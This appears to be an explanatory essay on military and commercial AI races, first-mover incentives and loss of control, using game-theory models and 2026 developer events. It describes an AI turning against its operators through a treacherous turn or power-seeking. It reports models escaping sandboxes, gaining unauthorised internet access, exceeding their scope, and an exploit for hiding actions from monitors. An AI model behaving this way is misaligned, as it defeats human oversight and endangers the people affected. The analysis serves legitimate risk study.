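# Military and security uses of AI, the incentive to act first, and the risk of losing control

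## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

Armed forces and intelligence services use artificial intelligence (AI) to pick out targets, advise commanders, steer drones, and attack or defend computer networks. Companies and governments also compete to build more general systems. Two common goals are artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people. Some researchers argue that rivalry over such systems gives each side a reason to move before the other does, and that moving early could end in a loss of control. Loss of control here means that AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them, and nobody can reliably correct or stop the systems.

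Much of the argument's vocabulary comes from the study of war, where the terms are older than AI and people already use them loosely.

### Preemption, prevention and the security dilemma

Preemption means acting first because one believes an opponent is about to act. The standard illustration comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, quoted in *Reciprocal Fear and Castle Doctrine* (Sethi, 2012). A householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would be content for the burglar to leave. But the burglar may fire first, thinking that the householder is about to shoot or that the householder expects the burglar to shoot.

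Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether such fears can build on each other until somebody fires, even when both sides calculate their best move. In the worked version in Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), the fears do not build gradually but either add nothing to the likelihood of war or make it certain. Let each side receive 1 if nobody attacks, 0 if both do, *h* if it attacks alone and −*h* if the other attacks alone. Let *P* be the chance that the other side attacks anyway, through error or malice. Attacking is then worth (1 − *P*)*h*, and waiting is worth (1 − *P*) − *Ph*, so attacking becomes the better choice once *P* exceeds 1 − *h*. In Schelling's example *h* is 0.5, so the limit is one half. Below the limit, both sides can see that neither has reason to strike, and the likelihood of war stays at the level set by accident and malice.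 Above it, both attack at once.

Schelling made an exception for people who shoot from nervousness, since each person's fright does increase the other's. The limit also becomes less reassuring as *h* grows. If *h* is 0.9, a one-in-ten chance of attack is enough to make both sides attack. The quantity *h* is a simple measure of first-mover advantage, the gain from acting, or from acquiring a capability, before a rival does. In Schelling's setup it also measures the damage from being hit first. The argument therefore depends heavily on how large an advantage people think AI will bring.

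Prevention, by contrast, means acting now because one expects an opponent to be stronger later, even though no attack is imminent. In Thucydides' history of the Peloponnesian War, envoys from Corinth scold the Spartans for waiting to face Athens until it is stronger. Their complaint is about Athens' growing power, and it would apply even if Athens were not about to attack.

Governments have an interest in blurring preemption and prevention, because preemption, unlike prevention, has long counted as self-defence. According to *Hitting First* (2020), a study of preventive attack, the 2002 US National Security Strategy openly declared a preventive attack option. Some critics called this a reckless break with doctrine, while others played down its novelty and described it as a timely adaptation of preemptive self-defence. Writing on AI also blurs the terms. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman,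 2024), an essay on a possible US–Chinese race to superintelligence, describes a strike on an unfinished AI project as "preemptive", although it would be preventive because no attack is imminent.

A security dilemma is a situation in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, even if neither side wants a fight. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the example of the British and German navies before 1914. Britain needed a fleet to keep its shipping lanes open. The Foreign Secretary, Edward Grey, argued that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain closer to Berlin. Jervis thought Grey was only half right, because the Germans knew that the British fleet could threaten their colonies and trade in any quarrel, whatever London intended.

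Jervis thinks that the fear of being exploited drives the dilemma more than anything else, and he explains it with two games. In the *stag hunt*, every hunter prefers to catch a stag together, but a hunter who expects the others to run off after rabbits does better to chase one too. In a single round of the *prisoner's dilemma*, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Most of the hope for cooperation lies in real situations that resemble the stag hunt. But Jervis adds that even a hunter who prefers venison and trusts his companions is likely to take the rabbit if he will starve without food today. American officials argued about the hydrogen bomb along these lines. Opponents of a crash programme thought that the United States could survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought that a Soviet lead made catastrophe all but certain.

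### Four early moves that are easy to confuse

Talk of "racing" or "going first" in AI covers acts by different parties, against different targets, with different ways of going wrong.

One way to act first is to deploy a system before it is safe. A company or an armed force does this, before testing has shown how the system behaves, because it expects a rival to get there sooner. This involves no attack, and any loss of control would come from a fault that more time might have exposed. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) recounts that Microsoft's chief executive, launching an AI-powered search engine in February 2023, declared that a race was starting that day, and that within weeks the company's chatbot had threatened users. The consequences were limited because the company could still change the product.

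A state may instead attack a rival's project through sabotage, a cyberattack or missile strikes on data centres. One proposal, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), would base a system of deterrence on the threat of such attacks. An attack of this kind is nearly always preventive. Whether it raises or lowers the risk of losing control is harder to tell than people tend to assume. A successful strike delays a system that might have escaped its makers' control, but it may also start a war or push the surviving projects to work faster and in secret.

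Delegation means giving a machine a decision that a person used to make, formally or in practice. An autonomous weapon system is the formal case, because once someone activates it, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A decision-support system analyses information and recommends actions to a human commander, who formally keeps the decision. But if the commander has ten seconds to decide and no means of checking the recommendation, the decision has in practice been delegated to the software. The motive for delegating is speed. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a loop in which AI quickens the pace of combat until people can no longer follow it, and commanders then delegate more decisions. They call the worst outcome a flash war, an exchange of automated attacks that happens too quickly for anyone to interrupt and without any leader deciding to strike first.

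In the last move, an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools and limited supervision, might act first against the people who could stop it. Its incentive would resemble the one in Schelling's staircase example, with the operators in the burglar's place. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes a related idea, the treacherous turn, in which a system appears aligned with its developers' aims during training and reveals other priorities once it is deployed and capable enough. Unlike the human moves, this one assumes an AI system with goals that correction would frustrate, some understanding of its situation, and a tendency toward power-seeking, which here means behaviour that gains or keeps resources, access or influence the operators did not intend the system to have. Evidence that military leaders rush to act is therefore not evidence that an AI system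 would scheme against its operators.

### The chain of claims

Put together, the case for worry runs through six claims.

1. Leaders believe that AI gives a large advantage to whoever has it first. At the extreme this is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to overpower all rivals.
2. Rivals cannot verify each other's restraint.
3. Acting early therefore looks better than waiting.
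4. Acting early means less testing, wider authority for machines, or open conflict.
5. Under those conditions, uncontrolled or power-seeking behaviour becomes likelier.
6. When it occurs, people cannot regain control.

The early claims are about what leaders believe and can observe, and a mistaken belief supports the argument as well as a true one. The last two are about how AI systems behave, which does not depend on what anyone believes.

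The most direct objection to the opening claim is that leads in AI do not last. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the technology spreads too fast, and reports that the performance gap between US and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. If he is right, a state that gives up safety to gain a few months makes a bad trade. He adds that the trade also assumes that oversight slows developers prohibitively and that speed without safeguards brings a net gain in security, and he disputes both assumptions. But a gap in performance scores is not the same as a gap in military power, since armed forces may use systems with similar scores very differently. More importantly, Abiri himself describes governments and companies that still act as if leads last. His evidence gives leaders a reason to stop believing this, but the pressure to act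 early will remain until they do.

If states are wrong about how much they would gain by acting first, the last step of the argument, the loss of control, would still be weaker. A state that rushes a mediocre system into service acts recklessly, but people can probably switch the system off.

### Why a state might accept the risk knowingly

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that leaders who understand the danger may still not stop. In their example, military leaders believe they have a 10 percent chance of losing control over weaponized superhuman AI if they give their weapons more autonomy, and a 99 percent chance of losing a war if they don't. Because people at war often see the conflict as a fight for existence, a rational leader might then accept a 10 percent chance of human extinction that would otherwise be unthinkable.

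Accepting the gamble takes less fanaticism than it seems to. If greater autonomy eliminated a 99 percent chance of defeat but carried a 10 percent risk of extinction, it would appeal to anyone who thought defeat more than about a tenth as bad as extinction (0.10 divided by 0.99). If the enemy automated as well and the chance of defeat fell only to 50 percent, that threshold would rise to about a fifth. The danger to everyone would also grow, because two independent 10 percent risks combine to 19 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues treat this as a collective action problem, in which choices that are sensible for each party are ruinous for all, and they consider a failure to coordinate and stop AI races the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe.

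Those percentages are all illustrative, and the argument depends mostly on the 99 percent. A government that faced a 30 percent chance of losing a limited war, and could expect to survive the loss, would have much less reason to gamble. As evidence that real leaders behave this way, the paper cites the Cold War, when both superpowers kept building arsenals that they feared could destroy them. It also cites President Kennedy's reported estimate that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis were "somewhere between one out of three and even." The Cold War does show leaders tolerating enormous risk for the sake of parity, but it is a weaker precedent for losing control of a machine, because in 1962 each government faced another that also wanted to survive and could back down.

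Not everyone reasons like the leader in the example. Katzke and Futerman recall that the physicist Arthur Compton, considering the possibility that the first atomic test would burn off the atmosphere, said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to take that chance. Whether a state acts like Compton or like the hypothetical general may depend on who takes part in the decision.

### Does the case for racing defeat itself?

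Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence should be afraid of racing. They grant that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are informed, rational and mainly concerned with survival. They say such an advantage requires a leap in capability too quick for other states to match, and that it must also undermine nuclear deterrence, so that a rival could no longer credibly threaten to retaliate.

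The first danger in the argument is war, because a nuclear power that expects to lose its deterrent has reason to attack the project while it is unfinished. The racing state could avoid this only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, could not see the project, or thought they were likely to win. But if rivals did not understand the stakes, there would be no motive for racing, and a project this large is unlikely to stay hidden. If rivals thought they were likely to win, the race would be too close to leave any margin for safety work. The racing state would also lose its lead if rivals could steal the research, but keeping them from stealing it would give them more reason to attack.

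A state that got past the threat of war would still have to control the system it had built. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely failure is, but they argue that the military assumption raises the danger in two ways. A system able to defeat great powers would, if uncontrolled, threaten the state that made it, and an advance fast enough to outpace every rival would leave little time to work out methods of control. The threat of retaliation would not help here. As former US Navy Secretary Richard Danzig put it, in a remark that Hendrycks and colleagues quote but Katzke and Futerman do not cite, "deterrence is a strategy for reducing attacks, not accidents." Katzke and Futerman add a separate danger, that whoever commands such a system could overthrow the government at home.

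The claim about severity holds almost by definition. The claim about likelihood depends on speed, and Katzke and Futerman allow in a footnote that a front-runner might pull away gradually, though they think this less likely because rivals would see it coming and gradual gains spread across borders. The dangers are also in some tension, because a slow lead gives rivals years to notice and attack but also gives engineers years to test, while a sudden lead gives both groups less time. A given project would therefore probably not face both dangers at full strength, although Katzke and Futerman could fairly reply that the data centres would be visible long before the leap.

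The larger difficulty is that a race can be dangerous without being self-defeating, as the paper's own example shows. In it, the United States is on the verge of superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it goes ahead. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China builds the system, which it considers just as bad as losing control. Such a state would go ahead, as the paper says. Racing becomes the worse choice only if the assumptions change. Adding a hypothetical 15 percent risk of a ruinous war, independent of the risk of losing control, would raise the danger of going ahead to 23.5 percent. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese project from 20 percent to 5 would also reverse the decision. Whether racing is self-defeating therefore depends on probabilities that nobody has measured.

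Katzke and Futerman argue that the contest is a *trust dilemma*, which has the same structure as Jervis's stag hunt. In their example, each state scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. (This assumes that the first payoff in each pair is the column player's. If it were the row player's, holding back would be the better choice whatever the rival did.) With the scores above, holding back is the better choice whenever the chance that the rival will also hold back exceeds one in nine, which makes cooperation look easy.

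The payoff of 0 makes being left behind only one point worse than a race that both sides run. If the winner can overpower everyone, as the argument assumes, the gap should be far larger. If the 0 were replaced with an invented −40 and the other numbers stayed the same, a state would need to be about 84 percent sure that its rival would hold back before restraint became the better choice. A government that fears its rival's victory much more than it fears the race is in the position of Jervis's starving hunter. One could defend the small gap by arguing that a mutual race is nearly as ruinous as losing one, since it may bring war or an uncontrolled system. That is the main point in dispute, and the military assumption alone cannot settle it.

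The argument still supports an important claim, though a narrower one than that racing defeats itself. If superintelligence would be as powerful as the advocates of racing say, two states that both race are likely to end up worse off than two that both refrain, and each has good reason to pay for verification. It does not follow that a state unable to check on its rival would do better to stop alone. Katzke and Futerman think that checking is feasible because the necessary data centres are large and conspicuous, but they concede that distributed training or more efficient algorithms could change that. Their critique also does not address people who want a general technological lead over China without a rush to superintelligence, a position they describe as the dominant one in US politics when they wrote.

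### What happens when the links multiply

Multiplying the probabilities of the six claims gives the probability that all of them are true. The figures below are invented to show the calculation. Each is the probability that a claim is true given that all the claims above it are true.

| Step | Invented probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders believe AI gives a large first-mover advantage | 0.8 | 0.80 |
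| Rivals cannot verify restraint | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| Acting early looks better than waiting | 0.6 | 0.34 |
| Early action cuts testing, widens machine authority or starts a conflict | 0.7 | 0.24 |
| Uncontrolled or power-seeking behaviour follows | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| People fail to regain control | 0.3 | 0.035 |

The product is about 3.5 percent, even though most of the steps are more likely than not. Raising every figure by ten percentage points, which is well within anyone's uncertainty, nearly triples the product, to 9.7 percent.

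A more serious problem than fragility is that people who fill in such tables tend to judge each step by itself, although multiplying is valid only if each figure is conditional on the earlier steps. This can produce large errors when the steps share causes. In another invented case, the world is equally likely to be tense, with rapid AI progress and deep distrust, or calm. Each of the six steps has a probability of 0.9 in the tense world and 0.3 in the calm one. Someone who considers each step in isolation will correctly give it a probability of 0.6, then multiply the six figures to get 4.7 percent. The true answer is the average of 0.9 to the sixth power and 0.3 to the sixth power, which is 26.6 percent. It is nearly six times as high because each step that comes true is evidence that the world is tense, which makes the later steps more likely.

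The steps in the AI case share causes. Grey and Segerie class race dynamics as a risk amplifier, a condition that raises every category of AI risk. Rapid progress makes the potential gains look larger, shortens the time for testing, and produces systems that are harder to control afterwards. Hostility between states undermines verification and makes waiting look foolish.

A common cause can also make one claim in the argument more likely and another less likely. A frightening accident with a half-tested system would make further accidents seem likelier, and might for that reason persuade leaders to slow down. Similarly, the more capable a system looks, the stronger the motives both to build it first and to be careful with it. Where the increase in caution is the larger effect, the simple product overstates the danger.

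Even if the product of the probabilities in the table is correct, it covers only one way of losing control, on one occasion. States will face this choice again with each new generation of systems and each crisis. If the risk is 3.5 percent each time, the chance of losing control at least once in ten independent occasions is about 30 percent. The table also omits the possibility that a careless developer with no rival loses control of a system. Judging how much rivalry matters would require comparing the chance of losing control with and without it, which is harder to estimate than any single line of the table.

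## Judging whether rivalry rewards early deployment

Acting early looks better than waiting only under certain beliefs about the prize, the danger and the rival, which several researchers have identified with formal models. The models below leave out sabotage and attacks on a rival's project, so in them a team or country can get ahead only by moving faster and taking less care.

### Trading safety for speed

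*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be any value between 0 and a maximum µ. Each also chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's precautions therefore reduce the risk of disaster only if that team wins.

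Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with *e* = 0 does not care who wins, while one with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking, because a team gains little from cutting corners when capabilities differ widely.

Suppose two teams have *e* = 1 and µ = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both are completely safe, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. But if one team lowers its safety to 0.9 while its rival stays at 1, it wins 59.5 percent of the time and its expected payoff rises to about 0.54. The rival then has a reason to lower its safety too. This stops when both reach 0.5. If one team alone went down to 0.4, it would again win 59.5 percent of the time, but its expected payoff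 would fall from 0.25 to 0.238 because the extra wins would not make up for the extra disasters. With both teams at 0.5, each team's expected payoff is half what it would be with full safety, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent.

The same comparison gives the general rule for teams that know nothing about capabilities. Reducing safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning rather than losing is worth *s* × *e*. But each of the *n* teams would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and the reduction makes those wins riskier by ε. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = µ/(*en*). If µ is at least *en*, teams choose full safety. More enmity or more teams therefore reduces safety.

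Information changes the result. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams gamble and strong ones can afford to be careful. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, just low enough to stay ahead of a second team that takes no precautions at all. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

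| Teams | Enmity *e* | Maximum µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The danger is always lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. Whether it is worse for them to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on enmity and on how much skill matters. Adding teams usually increases the danger, but it can reduce it when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. A reckless team can then win only if every team happens to be weak, which is less likely when there are more teams. With enmity (*e*) at 0.5 and the importance of skill (µ) at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3.0 to 1.3 percent.

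These teams choose only once, so they can use what they know only to decide how many corners to cut. If rivals can respond to each other over time, information also lets them reward restraint. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any moment. Secrecy makes restraint harder in their model because the longer a firm can hide its internal progress, the larger the lead it can build before its rival reacts. The result for teams that choose once therefore doesn't show that governments should keep rivals in the dark.

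### Two countries and one prize

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, ask whether a country would choose to hurry in the first place. Two countries each choose, without seeing the other's choice, between a baseline programme and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI. The model has four quantities:

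- *A* is the value of AGI to the country that develops it first.
- *B* is its value to the other country, which can still adopt the technology later.
- *x* is the chance that a country on the baseline programme finishes first when its rival accelerates. It is below one half. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance.
- *c* is the cost of a catastrophe or of instability, which both countries bear if either accelerates.

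Suppose the rival holds back. A country that also holds back expects 0.5*A* + 0.5*B*, and one that accelerates expects (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c*. Accelerating is therefore better when

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The left side is the extra chance of finishing first multiplied by the value of finishing first rather than second. If the rival accelerates, both countries bear *c* whether or not the first country accelerates, so *c* doesn't affect the comparison. Accelerating is then better by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), which is positive as long as finishing first is worth more than finishing second.

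In an invented example, let *A* be 100, *B* be 20 and *x* be 0.3. The gain from accelerating is 0.2 × 80, or 16. One country's expected payoffs, for two different values of *c*, are:

| Outcome | *c* = 10 | *c* = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 |
| Only this country accelerates | 66 | 46 |
| Only the rival accelerates | 34 | 14 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |

When *c* is 10, the country faces a prisoner's dilemma, because it does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, yet both would be better off if both held back. When *c* is 30, the country does better by matching its rival's choice, so mutual restraint and mutual acceleration can both be stable.

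When *c* is above 16, the better choice therefore depends on trust, so raising *c* past that point does not end the race by itself. These payoffs imply that holding back is better when the chance that the rival also holds back exceeds 16/*c*, which is 53 percent when *c* is 30 and 10 percent when *c* is 160. When *c* is 10, holding back is worse even if the rival is certain to do the same.

The model assumes that acceleration changes who gets AGI but not how soon its benefits arrive, so two countries that both accelerate are always worse off than two that both hold back. Someone who expects early cures or early profits would reject that assumption. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) starts from payoffs in which two unsafe players earn 2 each per round and two safe players earn 1 each, so without any added risk both players would prefer to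 race. Mutual safety gives a higher total payoff only when the maximum risk that a player can accumulate exceeds about 13 percent. People who put the danger well below such a level may see no reason to coordinate.

### What verification changes

Verification changes how confident each side can be in the other's restraint without changing the payoffs. When *c* is 30, a country will accelerate if it is 40 percent sure that its rival will show restraint, but will hold back if it is 80 percent sure. When *c* is 10, verification achieves nothing if each side chooses only once.

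It can help even there if the countries choose repeatedly. Abraham and colleagues consider a version in which AGI may or may not arrive in each round, and a country that catches its rival accelerating will accelerate for good. They also include interim returns, the benefits that each programme brings before AGI arrives. If those returns are the same for every choice, their condition for lasting restraint reduces to

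*c* > (chance that AGI arrives in a given round) × (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*).

A country that cheats gains only if AGI arrives before its rival responds, but its cheating causes the shared loss, *c*, no matter when AGI arrives. If *c* is 10 and the gain is 16, restraint can last as long as the chance of AGI arriving in the round is below 62.5 percent. If *c* is 2, the limit falls to 12.5 percent. In practice, a round lasts as long as cheating can stay hidden, so faster detection shortens the round and makes restraint easier to sustain.

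These limits are generous, because in the model a country that cheats loses its head start as soon as its rival responds, and both have an even chance again in the next round. In reality progress accumulates, so a country that had worked secretly for a year would still be ahead after its rival found out. It would therefore have more to gain from cheating than the formula includes.

### Whether shared catastrophe changes the game

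The main objection to describing the race as a prisoner's dilemma is that the race could ruin everyone who takes part. States would then be in an assurance game, like the stag hunt or the example with *c* at 30. Katzke and Futerman, who call this game a trust dilemma, add that verification can be far from perfect and still be enough, because a state needs less confidence that others will hold back as mutual restraint becomes more valuable compared with a mutual race.

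Despite their report's title, the model of Abraham and colleagues can express this objection as a claim that the shared cost, *c*, is larger than the gain from accelerating. But as with the trust dilemma's own payoffs, a belief in the power of superintelligence also raises the penalty for losing. If finishing second were worth −300 instead of 20 (the original model allows only positive values), the gain from accelerating would rise from 16 to 80, and a shared cost of 30 would no longer make restraint attractive, even toward a trusted rival. To establish that the race is an assurance game, one has to show that the shared danger grows faster than the penalty for losing.

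Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question the penalty as well as the danger. They accept that the case for racing, as its advocates present it, has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, but argue that those advocates may overestimate the benefits. They also argue that racing makes opponents more likely to race. A model in which both sides choose simultaneously leaves this effect out because it treats the rival's choice as fixed. In the example with *c* at 10, if a rival that would have held back accelerates in response, the comparison is between 60 and 50, and accelerating is the worse choice.

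Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, replies that hopes of cooperation apply to the time before a race begins. Once a race is under way and the rival will accelerate by default, a catastrophe harms every player, whoever causes it. That harm cancels out when a player compares deploying with waiting, so a larger catastrophe is no more of a deterrent. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which rational players deploy even though the expected value is negative, and finds that this region grows with the size of the catastrophe.

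In the table above, the shared cost cancels out, so if the rival accelerates, accelerating too is better by 16 whether *c* is 10 or 30. But this result assumes that the second country adds nothing to the danger the first has created, and Abraham and colleagues list that assumption among those that could change. Suppose one accelerating country creates a shared cost of 30 and two create a cost of 50. If its rival accelerates, a country would then expect 14 from holding back and 10 from accelerating, so holding back would be the better choice even without any trust.

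That example is at least as plausible as Tan's assumption, since two rushed projects offer more opportunities for failure than one. The exception is when a rival's project is almost certain to end in disaster, because a second project can then add little to the overall risk. Leaders who think a rival's system would probably be survivable should therefore worry more about the risk their own haste adds.

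Differences in strength also complicate the choice. The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a front-runner and a laggard that each either pause or race. It assigns racing a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of researchers, and measures the harm from losing control against a safe win worth 1. Both states race when that harm seems low and they are nearly level, and both pause when it is high enough. In between, there are two other possible situations. In one, each state would pause if it trusted the other to do so. In the other, the front-runner pauses while the laggard takes the opportunity to catch up.

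The last situation is a problem for campaigns that try to persuade whichever country is ahead. A leader with a comfortable margin may agree to stop, but its pause makes racing more attractive to a laggard that fears losing control less. Roussel and colleagues point to expert statements and opinion polls as signs that people see losing control as increasingly harmful. Those signs suggest that governments may come under more pressure to pause, but not that governments have changed how they weigh that danger against losing the race.

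### What developers did in 2026

Firms are not states, but in 2026 several of them had to decide whether to slow down while their rivals might not.

In February, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out publicly the safeguards it will apply as its models grow more capable. An earlier version had committed the company to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The news site Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This resembles the case in *Racing to the Precipice* where all competitors know one another's capabilities and the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows.

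OpenAI slowed down more than once. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, after a pause of 11 days according to a company statement in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

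Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their sandboxes and reach the live internet, and OpenAI said it had fixed these. Separately, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found an exploit that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but neither had verified the fixes (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 23 October 2026).

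These pauses count against the simplest prediction of a prisoner's dilemma, that a competitor never slows down unless its rivals do. But eleven days is a small sacrifice, and the incidents threatened OpenAI in particular. The company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A developer in that position can expect to lose customers and face legal claims that its rivals do not.

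A private cost of this kind works differently from the shared cost *c*. If a firm gains 16 by accelerating but expects to lose 20 as a result through lawsuits and lost business, it will hold back whether or not its rivals do. OpenAI's pauses may therefore reflect concern about liability and reputation more than fear of a catastrophe that would harm everyone. Tan predicts that accidents short of an existential disaster will not slow an AGI race, because they leave the winner-takes-all prize intact. OpenAI slowed down after such accidents but resumed training within weeks, so the record fits a weaker prediction, that such accidents slow a race only briefly.

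OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the case most relevant to early deployment, because the company gave up a planned release. But a firm can withhold a model from the public and still use it internally. Fudenberg and Koh distinguish between deployed capabilities, which rivals can see, and internal ones, which are often hidden. A firm that postpones releases but continues its research could look restrained while extending its lead.

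Fudenberg and Koh recount that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, known as *Pacing the Frontier*, urging the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed for this slowdown.

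Amodei's proposal and Anthropic's February revision are compatible if the company would hold back only when its competitors did too. But public support for a joint slowdown does not show which game the firms are in, because even in a prisoner's dilemma each player prefers joint restraint to a joint race and would want the others to slow down. Telling the games apart would require seeing what a firm did once it was confident that its rivals had stopped.

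### Commercial pressure and security pressure

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms care only about profit. Their capabilities can grow faster than safety research, and the further ahead capabilities get, the greater the risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. When the risk is low, the only equilibrium is for both firms to race. When it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium. At intermediate levels, racing and pacing can each be an equilibrium, so each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

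Suppose, as an invented example, that racing at full speed would raise both firms' profits by 20 percent a year and that safety research advances at half that speed. If both firms kept pace with safety research, their profits would grow by 10 percent a year. If their systems start out level with safety research, keeping pace together is worth at least as much to the firms as racing together when racing carries an effective risk of disaster of 10 percent a year or more. Most people would want to stop at a far lower risk, but the calculation leaves out harm to anyone other than the two firms. A pause also does not remove the risk at once, because existing systems remain dangerous until safety research catches up with them.

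Commercial pressure can also undo restraint that would otherwise make sense for national security. In the example with *c* at 30, two countries that trust each other hold back. Now suppose that there is a one-in-ten chance of AGI arriving each round, that each country sticks with one programme until AGI arrives, and that accelerating brings in extra revenue in the meantime. Under the conditions set out by Abraham and colleagues, about 1.6 of extra revenue per round, compared with a final prize of 100, is enough for a country to abandon mutual restraint, even if its view of the rival and of the danger hasn't changed.

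In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage and Sarah Kreps disagree about speed, and their disagreement partly reflects this distinction. Brundage argues that competition leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security, and says this is already visible in the commercial sector. Kreps, who is concerned with relations between states, thinks the greater danger is a long period of uncertainty about what rivals can do, so a faster, more transparent race might be more stable. Both could be right, since a short race might reduce miscalculation between governments but give engineers less time to find faults.

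The two pressures are harder to separate in practice because companies have an interest in presenting one as the other. Abiri documents how developers and officials use rivalry with China to argue against regulation. In submissions to the US government, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google described a global competition whose outcome would depend on policy decisions. A company's business plan has also been used as evidence of a contest between states. Roussel and colleagues recount that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, opposed a moratorium on superintelligence by pointing to the Chinese company Alibaba. Its chief executive had announced a roadmap toward superintelligence with more than 53 billion dollars of investment.

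One way to tell the pressures apart is to ask which competitor a developer fears. If an American developer refuses to slow down for fear that another American developer would overtake it, a law that binds both can remove that fear. If it fears a Chinese competitor, the same law would not remove the fear and may strengthen it. Some critics also warn that government intervention would mainly protect established firms and their profits.

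## Judging whether a state would attack a rival's AI project

A government that fears losing the AI race could slow its rival down instead of speeding up its own work. It could corrupt a training run, cut the power to a data centre or bomb the building. Judging whether it would do so means comparing what it expects from fighting with what it could get by bargaining. Political scientists worked out that comparison for ordinary wars decades ago.

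### When no peaceful division holds

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) examines why rational governments go to war. War destroys things that both sides value, so two such governments should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. One of Fearon's explanations is that no such settlement exists when whoever attacks first gains a large enough advantage.

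Suppose states A and B divide something worth 1, with *x* going to A and 1 − *x* to B. If A strikes first, it wins the war with probability *p_f*. If B strikes first, A wins with the lower probability *p_s*. War costs A *c_A* and B *c_B*, both measured as shares of the prize. A expects *p_f* − *c_A* from striking first, so it keeps the peace only if

*x* ≥ *p_f* − *c_A*.

B expects 1 − *p_s* − *c_B* from striking first, and it keeps the peace only if its own share, 1 − *x*, is at least that large. This means that

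*x* ≤ *p_s* + *c_B*.

Some division satisfies both sides only if the lower limit on *x* does not exceed the upper one:

*p_f* − *p_s* ≤ *c_A* + *c_B*.

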